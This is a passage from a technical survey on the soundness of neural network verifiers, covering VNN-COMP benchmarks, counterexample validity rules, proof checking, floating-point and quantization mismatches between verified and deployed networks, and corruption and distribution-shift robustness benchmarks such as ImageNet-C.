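PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported no false proofs, but neither supports the vision transformers. They also proved none of the ordinary instances on the average-pooling networks. A verifier that always returns "unknown" would pass this test, so reporting no false proofs means little without the number of true proofs.

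### How large a bug the benchmark can detect

Zhou and colleagues also deliberately put bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. In one experiment, the altered verifiers skipped a random share of the new cases at each step of branch-and-bound. On four small convolutional networks, the first false proof appeared only when the share reached 38% to 45%. In another experiment, they shrank the ball and the bounds inside the network, and the reduction had to reach 26% to 50% before a false proof appeared.

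These thresholds are high. Shrinking the ball by 5% leaves the planted counterexample outside it, so a verifier with that bug could report a false proof. The altered verifiers probably did not because the networks are hard to verify. The unaltered α,β-CROWN, using the same kind of splitting, proved only 35% of even the ordinary instances of this architecture. A subtle bug can therefore pass the benchmark and still produce false proofs on networks that are easier to verify.

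The networks are small for the same reason. On larger ones, verifiers would more often run out of time or not support the network, and their bugs would stay hidden. As a result, the tests miss bugs that occur only at large scale.

The 2026 competition used a new version with 60 instances and much larger inputs, each of about 12,000 numbers. α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 45 instances and Vibecheck for 39, so the best tools can now find many of the hidden counterexamples. An instance cannot expose a false proof if the verifier finds the counterexample first. Zhou and colleagues recommend retraining the networks against stronger attacks as these appear.

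Another test takes less computation and checks the verifier's intermediate bounds. ACT's developers run the network on sampled inputs and check that the values inside it stay within the bounds the verifier computed. A value outside its bounds reveals a bug even if the final label is correct. Sampling can still miss an error that affects only a small part of the ball.

### Questions with answers known in advance

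The correct answers in SAT ReLU, a benchmark by Edoardo Manino, come from Boolean logic. A Boolean formula combines variables that are each true or false, and it is satisfiable if some choice of values makes it true. Manino generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with 2 to 100 variables, then turned each into a small ReLU network. Each network has a counterexample exactly when its formula is satisfiable.

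Each formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. The unit

max(0, c − a − b)

outputs 1 for that combination and 0 for the other seven. Let y₁ be 1 minus the sum of all such units. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, then y₁ reaches 1 exactly when every clause is true.

A verifier also considers inputs such as 0.5, which have no meaning in the formula. To exclude them, let y₂ be the sum over all variables of

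max(0, a) − 2 · max(0, a − 0.5),

which is zero at a = 0 and a = 1 and positive in between. A counterexample is then an input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. (This construction has as many units as Manino's, one per clause and two per variable, but his may differ in detail.)

In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100 instances correctly. Unlike SoundnessBench, the benchmark also includes instances whose known answer is "proved", so it can expose a tool that wrongly reports violations. But its networks contain only fully connected layers with ReLU units, so it could not have revealed the average-pooling bug. The organisers plan to explore using known answers directly in the scoring.

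### When a counterexample counts as valid

Since the competition uses counterexamples to refute proofs, it needs a rule for which ones are valid. Rounding makes validity hard to judge near the boundary, because the verifier and the organisers' program may compute slightly different scores for the same input. Earlier editions therefore accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by no more than a small tolerance.

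The tiny network from the previous section shows how a correct proof can be penalised. At the image (0.5, 0.5), the smallest lead of label A within an ℓ∞ budget of ε is 0.25 − 2ε. If ε is 0.1249998 and we ignore rounding, the smallest lead is 0.0000004, so the network is robust and a good verifier answers "proved". Another verifier returns the input (0.625, 0.625), where A and B tie, which the competition treats as a violation. This input is outside the ball by only 0.0000002, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ on the input accepts it. The proof is still correct, because the input violates the property only for a slightly larger ball. But if the organisers treat the accepted input as decisive, they penalise the proof.

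Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 competition twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The official ranking used the scores with no tolerance. With the tolerance, the number of incorrect results rose from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 0 to 19 for NNV. All the additional errors were "proved" answers that had counted as correct with no tolerance.

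The 2026 organisers introduced a new check:

- The input must satisfy the specification exactly.
- The organisers run the network on it with fixed software (ONNX Runtime 1.26.0) on the processor of the machine that the team chose.
- If the resulting output also satisfies the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct and can refute another tool's proof.
- If the output misses by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample cannot refute a proof.

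Under this rule, the input (0.625, 0.625) fails because it is outside the ball. The corner (0.6249998, 0.6249998) is inside, and A leads there by only 0.0000004, so a tool that submits it gets full points, as does a tool that answers "proved". The new rule protects correct proofs but can still reward contradictory answers. For this network, that can happen at any ε that is at least 0.12495 but less than 0.125. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since even the reference program rounds its results.

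### Incorrect results in 2026

The competition counts both wrong answers and missing counterexamples as incorrect results. The table gives the figures for the regular track. SafeNLP is a benchmark of sentence classifiers, and ACAS Xu is a set of networks for aircraft collision warnings.

| Tool | Incorrect or missing counterexample | Accepted answers | Where the penalties occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
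| Agate | 955 | 254 | 661 on safeNLP, the rest on 16 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 | 7 on a distribution-shift benchmark, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 | A benchmark of image generators |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | SoundnessBench |

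These figures are not counts of false proofs, because tools are also penalized for invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The safeNLP results support this explanation. The best tools found valid counterexamples for 662 instances, and Agate received 661 penalties, so it had probably identified almost all of the violations correctly. But the bug doesn't explain all of Agate's penalties. On a power-grid benchmark, it received 15, although α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 instances. If those proofs are right, at least eight of Agate's answers were wrong.

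A false proof raises certified accuracy above its true value, while a corrupted counterexample leaves it unchanged. Separate counts of the two errors would therefore be much more useful than a combined count to anyone choosing a verifier.

Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v had no recorded errors. This is good evidence that Vibecheck is sound, because it solved all 100 SAT ReLU instances and 53 of the 60 in SoundnessBench. But a proof counts as correct if no other tool can refute it, so a verifier with no recorded errors could still be unsound.

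### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also record a proof of its result so that a separate, simpler program can check it. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced a way to do this for verifiers that split cases and solve systems of linear inequalities. The proof is a tree with the same splits as the verifier's search. Each branch ends with a short list of numbers that shows that no counterexample exists in that case.

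The tiny network illustrates such a list. With ε = 0.1 and both z₁ and z₂ at least zero, the score of B is 2x₁ − 1. A counterexample would have to satisfy two inequalities:

2x₁ − 1 ≥ 0.25 and x₁ ≤ 0.6.

Multiplying the first inequality by 1 and the second by 2, then combining them, cancels the variable and leaves 1.2 ≥ 1.25, which is false. The checker needs only these two multipliers for this case. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution.

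The checker confirms that the splits cover every possibility, then repeats the arithmetic for each case. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) explains that the record must also justify any tighter bounds that the verifier derived from the behaviour of ReLU units. If rounding led the verifier to a false conclusion, the check fails and the user gets a warning. The property may still hold when a check fails, because the verifier may have reached a true conclusion but recorded a faulty proof.

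After a successful check, users have to trust only the checker, not the verifier. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that this is a gain because verifiers are too complex to verify directly, while a checker can be small enough to formally prove correct. The checker also has to read the network and the property independently. If it took its inequalities from a verifier that had misread a pooling layer, it could approve a valid proof about the wrong network.

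The main drawback of proofs is their size, which can grow exponentially with the size of the network. A method that always produced short proofs would settle a major open problem in complexity theory (whether NP equals coNP). *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that large proofs take up a lot of memory and that verifiers have to switch off some optimisations while recording them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports a method that makes proofs 37% to 82% smaller and 30% to 88% faster to check, but increases verification time by 7% to 20%.

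*PICID* (2025) reports only one known formally verified checker for neural network proofs, and it doesn't support basic optimisations that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks. The paper's own tool, built on Marabou, writes proofs in Alethe, a standard format that existing checkers can read. More than 99% of its proofs passed the check. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require proofs for "proved" answers, but its organisers list requiring them as a long-term goal.

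## Differences between the verified network and the deployed program

A correct proof about a network may not hold for the deployed program. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, while the deployed program rounds after almost every operation. The order of its operations depends on the hardware, the software library and the batch size (the number of inputs processed at once).

The network file doesn't specify these details. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a verifier checks the ONNX translation of a network, and that ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. The ONNX documentation describes convolution, the basic operation of most image classifiers, in a single sentence.

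### Rounding and the order of operations

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision (float32), the usual default in machine learning, keeps 24 binary digits, and double precision (float64) keeps 53. The number 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25 digits, so single precision rounds it to 2²⁴. A program that works from left to right therefore gets

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0 in single precision, but 1 in double precision.

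The order of operations also matters. In single precision, 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 because the large numbers cancel before the program adds the small one.

Every unit in a layer adds up many products, and fast programs split that sum into parts. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) describes an image that lies almost exactly between two classes. The network labelled it "shirt" with a probability of 0.50000011 on an Intel processor and "coat" with a probability of 0.49999996 on an AMD processor. For an image classified with 98.7% confidence, the outputs differed only in the eighth decimal place.

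Schlögl and colleagues ran fixed networks on 75 platforms and got up to 26 different lists of output probabilities for the same input. On ordinary processors (CPUs), the result depended on how many numbers the chip adds in parallel and on the number of cores, but repeated runs on one machine always gave the same result. On GPUs, 39 of 99 outputs varied between runs. The software briefly times several convolution algorithms before the first image and picks the fastest, so other activity on the machine can change which algorithm it picks. One GPU produced four different outputs in 33 runs.

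### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the network as a function over the real numbers, and practically sound if they hold for every output the program can produce in its deployment environment. If the order of operations varies between runs, the same input can produce different outputs, and the proof has to cover them all.

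A verifier's interval bounds can exclude the value the deployed program computes if the two add numbers in different orders. This can happen even though the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up to allow for rounding errors. Suppose a layer adds 1, 1 and 2²⁴ in single precision. If the verifier computes (1 + 1) + 2²⁴, every step is exact, and both bounds are 2²⁴ + 2. A program that computes (2²⁴ + 1) + 1 gets 2²⁴, which lies outside the bounds.

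If the verifier had used the program's order of addition, its limits would have been 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 4, which contain the program's result. This always works when the order, precision and rounding rule are known, because at each addition the program's rounded result cannot fall below a limit the verifier has rounded down or rise above one it has rounded up. The limits are not guaranteed to contain the result of adding in a different order.

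Szász and colleagues show that no simple rule, such as adding the largest numbers first, always finds the order with the lowest result. They suspect that finding it is NP-hard. However, a verifier doesn't need the exact worst order to be sound, only a limit that no order can cross. For n numbers, a standard bound on the rounding error is

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ (n − 1) · u · Σ_i |x_i|,

where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. It holds for every order, provided that each addition rounds to the nearest number and nothing overflows. For 1, 1 and 2²⁴ it allows an error of about 2, exactly what the program above made. The drawback is that such bounds are often far larger than the actual error, so the verifier proves less.

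### An experiment with altered networks

Szász and colleagues also tested verifiers on networks that they had altered to work normally in some environments and fail in others. They started with a robustly trained MNIST classifier. One altered version had an accuracy of 98.11% in double precision and 0.11% in single precision, with the same weights and images. Another had an accuracy of 0.11% in double precision and 98.11% in single precision.

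Three more versions were sensitive to the order of operations. The table gives the accuracy of one of them in eight environments. PyTorch and Flux are machine learning libraries.

| Library and hardware | Batch size 1 (%) | Batch size 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11 | 98.11 |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11 | 0.11 |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11 | 98.11 |

In three of the four rows, changing only the batch size switches the network between working and failing.

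Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the altered networks and the first 100 test images. A practically sound verifier should have certified none of the images, because some order or precision makes the network mislabel them. Of the three failures that depended on order, all ten configurations caught the easiest, four caught the next, and none caught the hardest. None caught the failure that depended on precision either.

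These results prove that the verifiers' guarantees don't extend to every environment, but two of the failures need qualification. In the precision test, the verifier assumed one number format and the network failed in another. Users can avoid this mismatch if they know the deployment format. The hardest order-sensitive network worked normally in all eight environments, but Szász and colleagues still count it as a failure because another environment could use an order that triggers the fault.

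The altered networks were built to fail, so the fall from 98.11% to 0.11% doesn't indicate how ordinary networks behave. The result matters most to people who receive networks from untrusted suppliers, because a proof about the function over real numbers cannot rule out such a fault.

### How often rounding affects ordinary networks

Rounding can change a label only if the leading score is very close to the next one. Schlögl and colleagues report that label changes were rare, so test accuracy doesn't reveal the differences between platforms. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) found none in its trials with two 16-bit formats. (The paper's invented example of a change is misleading. Rounding reverses a lead of 0.02 in it, but only because one score moves by 0.0203, about a hundred times the 0.0002 stated.)

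The number format makes a large difference. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only eight significant binary digits. In *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), a study of text classifiers, changing the batch shape changed 2 of 64 labels in bfloat16. Moving the classifiers from PyTorch to ONNX Runtime changed no labels and shifted the scores by less than a millionth. With so few texts, the first result is compatible with a rate of 1% to 11%, and the second with a rate of up to about 5%.

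*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared bfloat16 with float16, which keeps eleven binary digits, in four language models. The probability of the most likely next word varied between runs about 4 to 11 times as much in bfloat16 as in float16. Bfloat16 rounds eight times as coarsely, so one would expect a ratio of this size.

The largest differences come from a language model that writes whole answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, put medical questions to the same model on a single device and on two GPUs with different serving software. About a quarter of the outputs differed on one set of questions and 46% on another. These percentages are not comparable with rates of label change, because a language model chooses each word based on the previous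 ones. One early change can alter the rest of the answer, and the new answer may be equally correct. Putting the questions to the model twice on a single device would show how much of the difference comes from the move to two GPUs.

Besides rounding, faulty operations and different treatment of special values such as infinity can make platforms disagree. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found both causes when they assembled 100,000 artificial networks from pieces of real ones and ran them on five kinds of AI hardware. With NVIDIA as the baseline, the outputs agreed within a small tolerance in 99.8% of cases on AMD, 99.6% on Intel, 95% on Huawei and 86% on a Mac. The networks were random combinations with random inputs, so these figures measure compatibility, not how often a working classifier changes its label.

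An attacker can often find inputs that cause these disagreements, even though they are otherwise rare. Researchers at BIFOLD, a Berlin AI institute, made images that a network classifies differently depending on which mathematical library it uses. The medical study also searched for images that a single device classifies correctly and a multi-GPU system does not. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, the search succeeded on 27% of images for an 18-layer residual network on two GPUs, using the serving software DeepSpeed. Running the few most sensitive layers in higher precision reduced the success rate to zero, but images on which the two systems disagree may still exist within the budget, because the search could have missed them.

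### Certificates that include rounding

For verification, the more direct question is how many certified images have a counterexample in the deployed program. Jia and Rinard's *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) found false proofs from two verifiers by searching for inputs at which rounding changes the result. A complete verifier is especially vulnerable to rounding errors because it can certify a ball that almost touches the boundary between two classes.

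In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) studied a more cautious kind of certificate, based on a Lipschitz bound. The certifier calculates exactly but assumes that the network does too. For three ordinary single-precision networks, he found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual ℓ2 budgets of 0.141 to 0.3, a PGD search found no counterexample for any certified test image. This is good evidence that rounding has little effect on these certificates in practice, although the search could have missed counterexamples.

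The result was different when Murray altered the weights of the three networks, as an attacker could, to enlarge their rounding errors. The changes lowered the networks' accuracy by less than two points. The same search then refuted 24 certificates on MNIST, 204 on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or between 0.25% and 7.9% of those issued.

Murray's own certifier adds a term for rounding. It requires the lead of the top label over every other label j to satisfy

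f_y(x) − f_j(x) > L_j ε + E_j,

where L_j limits how fast the lead can change and E_j bounds the effect of rounding everywhere in the ball. It rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. The table gives its certified accuracy. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and used the measurements to tighten E_j. EMNIST is a set of handwritten characters, here with 62 classes.

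| Data | ℓ2 budget | Rounding ignored (%) | Rounding included (%) | Included, with measurements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| EMNIST | 0.3 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

Murray attributes the heavy loss on CIFAR-10 to the inputs, whose norm is much larger relative to the perturbation budget ε than it is on EMNIST. The bound on rounding error grows with the norm of the input, while the allowance for the perturbation gets smaller as ε does. The size of the network doesn't explain the loss, because the EMNIST and CIFAR-10 networks have the same architecture.

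The certifier can no longer rule out an error on the images that lost their certificates, but those certificates aren't known to be false. ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, loses far more in single precision. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy falls from 41.26% to 0.02%. Neither tool certified any image in float16, although many deployed networks use 16-bit formats.

Murray's guarantee covers only fully connected networks and assumes standard rounding. He ran the networks with a simple program instead of TensorFlow, which departs from that standard by replacing extremely small numbers with zero. His Python certifier is not formally verified, although the theory behind it is.

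### Quantization and pruning

Quantization stores a network's weights, and often its intermediate values, with fewer bits, for example as 8-bit integers. This saves memory and time, but it produces a different network, so a proof for the original network may not hold for the quantized one.

The tiny network from the section on verifiers illustrates this. Label A had a constant score of 0.25, and its smallest lead in the ball was 0.05. If quantization rounds the network's constants to multiples of 0.2, the weights of 1 and −1 stay the same, but 0.25 becomes 0.2. Both labels then score 0.2 at (0.6, 0.6), so the robustness property fails. A test on the original image (0.5, 0.5) would not reveal the problem, because that image still gets label A with a lead of 0.2.

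The original proof can sometimes be extended to the deployed program. If no score changes by more than d anywhere in the ball, the lead shrinks by at most 2d. For the tiny network, a limit of 0.02 would leave a lead of at least 0.01, so the proof would still hold. Differential verifiers compute limits on how far the scores of a quantized or pruned network can differ from the original's. According to Murray, they assume that both versions use exact arithmetic, so the remaining rounding needs a separate bound.

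Bit-exact verification analyses the quantized program itself. It represents each stored value as a fixed number of bits and reproduces every operation, including rounding and overflow, as the machine performs it. A proof then covers the actual program under the modelled rules. Integer sums also give the same result in any order, as long as nothing overflows. Quantized networks are still not always reproducible, because some steps usually remain in floating point. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) studies the resulting differences in language models with 8-bit integers.

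One can also apply the bit-exact approach to floating-point code. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a function used in some networks:

s(x) = x / (1 + |x|).

Over the real numbers, s(x) increases with x. In single precision, s(15) is 0.9375, but s(15.00000286) is about 0.93749994, because rounding makes the denominator too large. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would therefore report as proved a property that the C program violates.

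Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such programs with known answers. On average, the tools answered correctly in 11% of cases and incorrectly in 3%, so more than a fifth of their answers were wrong. They also could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Bit-exact proofs are the right kind of evidence for a deployed program, but these tools cannot yet provide them for networks of useful size.

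Measurements confirm that robustness has to be tested again after compression. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does It Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, found that robustness doesn't rise or fall steadily with the number of bits. Some images lose their robustness when the network is quantized, and others gain it. *HYDRA* (2020), by Sehwag and colleagues, reports that standard pruning, which removes weights by setting them to zero, can also reduce the robust accuracy of a robustly trained network while leaving its clean accuracy high.

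### Resizing, compression and cropping

A deployed classifier rarely receives input in the form assumed during verification. A typical program decodes a compressed photograph, resizes and crops it, and rescales the pixel values before running the network. The ε-ball in a proof is usually defined over the numbers that enter the network, whereas a user or attacker changes the photograph.

Some preprocessing steps preserve the guarantee. If the program shrinks an image by averaging blocks of four pixels, an ℓ∞ change of ε in the photograph becomes a change of at most ε in the result. Bicubic resizing can enlarge the change because it gives some pixels negative weights. Halfway between two pixels, a common version uses the weights −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16, whose absolute values add up to 1.25. In two dimensions the factor is 1.25², or about 1.56, so a change of 8/255 in the photograph can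 become 12.5/255 at the network's input, which a proof for 8/255 doesn't cover.

JPEG compression is harder to describe with a norm. It splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds the strength of each pattern in a block. A small change may disappear in the rounding, or push a value to the next step and alter pixels across the block. Cropping can cause still larger changes, because moving the crop by one pixel can turn a pixel at a sharp edge from black to white, a change of 255/255.

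Even simple rescaling can invalidate a comparison. Many programs subtract an average from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a perturbation budget of ε = 8/255 in the image becomes 32/255 in the rescaled input. An engineer who verifies only the part after rescaling but keeps ε at 8/255 has proved robustness to image changes of only 2/255.

The safest approach is to include the preprocessing steps in the network that is verified and attacked. If a verifier cannot handle a step, an engineer can still attack the whole program and state that the proof covers only the computation after preprocessing.

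### Testing the exported program

Because of these differences, robustness should be measured on the exported program, in the environment where it will run. An attack that submits its images to that program gives a valid upper bound on the program's robust accuracy, because every counterexample has passed through the actual rounding and preprocessing. If the program provides no gradients, the engineer can compute them on the research version and test the resulting images on the exported one. A gradient-free attack such as Square Attack is a useful addition.

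The engineer should also run both versions on the same unaltered and attacked images and compare the labels image by image, because two versions with equal accuracy can fail on different images. On a GPU, the engineer should repeat the test several times and cover every batch size that the service will use. The largest score difference in these runs shows which images have a dangerously small lead, but it doesn't bound the difference for untested images in the ball.

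If batch size changes the results, special matrix-multiplication routines can remove the effect. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, these routines made the scores identical to the last bit across batch shapes and eliminated both label changes. At large batch sizes, they took about 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as the standard routines. Switching to them also changed 2 of 64 labels for one bfloat16 classifier, so the engineer has to repeat the robustness test afterward.

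A robustness figure for a deployed program should come with a record of:

- the exported file and its checksum;
- the versions of the export tool, runtime, mathematical library and hardware driver;
- the processor or GPU model, and the number of cores or devices;
- the number formats of the weights, inputs and intermediate sums;
- the batch sizes tested;
- the preprocessing library and its settings for resizing, cropping, compression and rescaling.

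For the same reason, VNN-COMP fixes the runtime and processor it uses to check counterexamples. A change to any item on the list calls for a new comparison with the previous version, even if the weights are the same.

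## Robustness to the inputs a deployed network receives

An exported program that reproduces the tested network exactly can still fail, because cameras and users supply inputs unlike the test images. In ordinary use, nobody is searching for the most harmful input change within a set limit, so accuracy under deployment conditions is a more useful measure than worst-case robustness.

Those conditions can differ from the test set in two ways. A corruption, such as noise, blur, fog or heavy compression, degrades an image. In a natural distribution shift the image is intact but comes from a different place, device or time: a hospital buys a new scanner, or a road-sign classifier trained in Germany goes on sale in Spain. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as an average:

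E_c [ P(C(c(x)) = y) ],

where C is the classifier and c is a corruption, drawn according to how often it occurs in the world. As with probabilistic robustness, a high score doesn't rule out worst-case failures.

### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). The benchmark is meant for networks that have not been trained on these corruptions.

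Write E_{s,c} for a network's error rate on corruption c at severity s. The benchmark divides each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and averages the ratios:

CE_c = Σ_s E_{s,c} / Σ_s E_{s,c}(AlexNet), mCE = (1/15) Σ_c CE_c.

The result is the mean corruption error (mCE). AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a standard residual network, has an mCE of 76.7% but an average error rate of about 61%. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's error rates on the corruptions, which average 78.9%. Multiplying each by ResNet-50's ratio for that corruption and averaging the results gives the 61% figure.

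Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's error on each corruption by AlexNet's error, because some corruptions are harder than others. They say that any network could serve as the reference, even one that is always wrong. But the choice of reference can change which of two networks scores better. The table uses AlexNet's real errors on two corruptions and invented errors for networks A and B.

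| Network | Brightness | Gaussian noise | Average error | mCE over the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 88.6% | 72.6% | 100% |
| A | 30% | 75% | 52.5% | 68.9% |
| B | 36% | 68% | 52.0% | 70.2% |

B makes fewer errors, but A has the better mCE. AlexNet, the reference network, has a lower error rate on brightness than on noise, so each point of error on brightness counts as 1/0.565 = 1.77 points, against 1.13 for noise. If the reference network were always wrong, the mCE would equal the average error and B would have the better score.

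The mCE also depends on clean accuracy, since a network that makes fewer errors on ordinary photographs usually makes fewer on blurred ones. The relative mCE removes this effect by subtracting clean error from the error on corrupted images, both for the network and for AlexNet. ResNet-50's error rises by about 37 points, from 23.9% on clean images to about 61% on corrupted ones, while AlexNet's rises by about 35 points, from 43.5% to 78.9%. ResNet-50's relative mCE is therefore 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's, and Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed between the two.

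Small differences in procedure affect the score. The ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so the noise test also measures robustness to mild compression, and anyone who regenerates the noise without saving the images as JPEGs tests slightly different images. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that such variants exist and states which AlexNet figures it used. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) drew its test images from 19 corruptions, including the four that Hendrycks and Dietterich had set aside for validation. Adding these four would lower AlexNet's average error by 0.8 points, but would lower it more for a network tuned on them.

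Averaging error over severities can hide that one model does better than another at some severities and worse at others. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) found that a model that outperforms another at a given severity may lose its advantage under a slightly stronger shift of the same type. Publishing the error at each severity avoids this problem.

### Natural shifts and effective robustness

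Test sets for natural shift consist of unmodified images with labels that ImageNet networks can produce. The best known are:

- *ImageNetV2*, a new collection of photographs that follows the original ImageNet procedure;
- *ObjectNet*, household objects photographed in people's homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints;
- *ImageNet-R*, 30,000 paintings, sketches, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes;
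- *ImageNet-A*, photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

The clean test has to cover the same classes as the test it is compared with. For ImageNet-R, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* measured clean accuracy on the 200 matching classes and let the networks choose only among those, because choosing among 200 labels is easier than choosing among 1,000.

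Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* and found that accuracy on most naturally shifted test sets follows clean accuracy closely. Higher accuracy under shift is therefore weak evidence of robustness. In their example, one network's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under shift, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second network is more accurate on both test sets, but it loses 14 percentage points while the first loses 5.

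Their remedy is effective robustness, the accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts:

ρ = acc_shift − β(acc_clean).

The function β is found by converting both accuracies to logits, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and fitting a line to networks with ordinary training. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) fitted such a line to the average accuracy over several shifts and found a slope of 0.76 and an intercept of −1.49. For a network with 80% clean accuracy, the logit is 1.39 and the line gives 0.76 × 1.39 − 1.49 = −0.44, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 39%. If the network scores 50% on the shifted sets, its effective robustness is 50 − 39 = 11 percentage points.

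A training method can raise ρ while making a network worse if it lowers clean accuracy a lot and accuracy under shift a little. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, τ, which is the change in accuracy under shift that the method causes, and a useful method has to both raise ρ and have a positive τ.

Controlling for clean accuracy removes some apparent advantages in robustness. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of gradually increasing shifts, larger networks were more accurate under shift. Once the analysis accounted for clean accuracy, the correlation between size and robustness in one family of networks turned negative (−0.36), so size did not explain the gain.

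The baseline is harder to choose for networks trained on other data. CLIP, a network trained on images and captions from the web, can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet labels, and it lies far above the line. But CLIP was trained on a different distribution from ImageNet, so its ImageNet accuracy may be a poor guide to its general quality. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) predicted accuracy under shift from several clean test sets instead of one, and CLIP's advantage disappeared. An effective-robustness figure therefore needs to be reported with the clean test sets and networks used for its baseline.

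### Current results

The table shows results from *DINOv3* (2025). Each network stayed fixed while the researchers trained a single linear layer on ImageNet to predict labels from its output. The ImageNet-C column is an error measure, so lower is better. The other columns give accuracy in percent.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
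| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 30.0 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 24.1 |

PEcore leads or ties on every natural shift, but DINOv3 does best on corruptions, so no single network here is the most robust. SigLIP 2 is more accurate than DINOv2 on ImageNet and all four natural-shift datasets but clearly worse on corruptions.

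Progress has been uneven across test sets. ImageNet-A was once close to impossible for networks weaker than the ResNet-50 used to select its images, but Taori and colleagues found that stronger networks gained at least eight points on it for every point they gained on ImageNet. The drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 has hardly changed. In 2020, the best network trained on extra data lost 7.5 points, and DINOv3 loses 7.0. Part of DINOv3's loss may not reflect a lack of robustness, because its researchers used the ImageNet validation images to choose settings, which can slightly inflate the ImageNet score.

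### When the training data contain the test corruptions

ImageNet-C measures how a network handles unfamiliar corruptions only if the network did not see similar ones in training. That was true of networks trained on ImageNet alone, but Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that it is probably not true of networks trained on web images. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found noisy, blurred and pixelated pictures.

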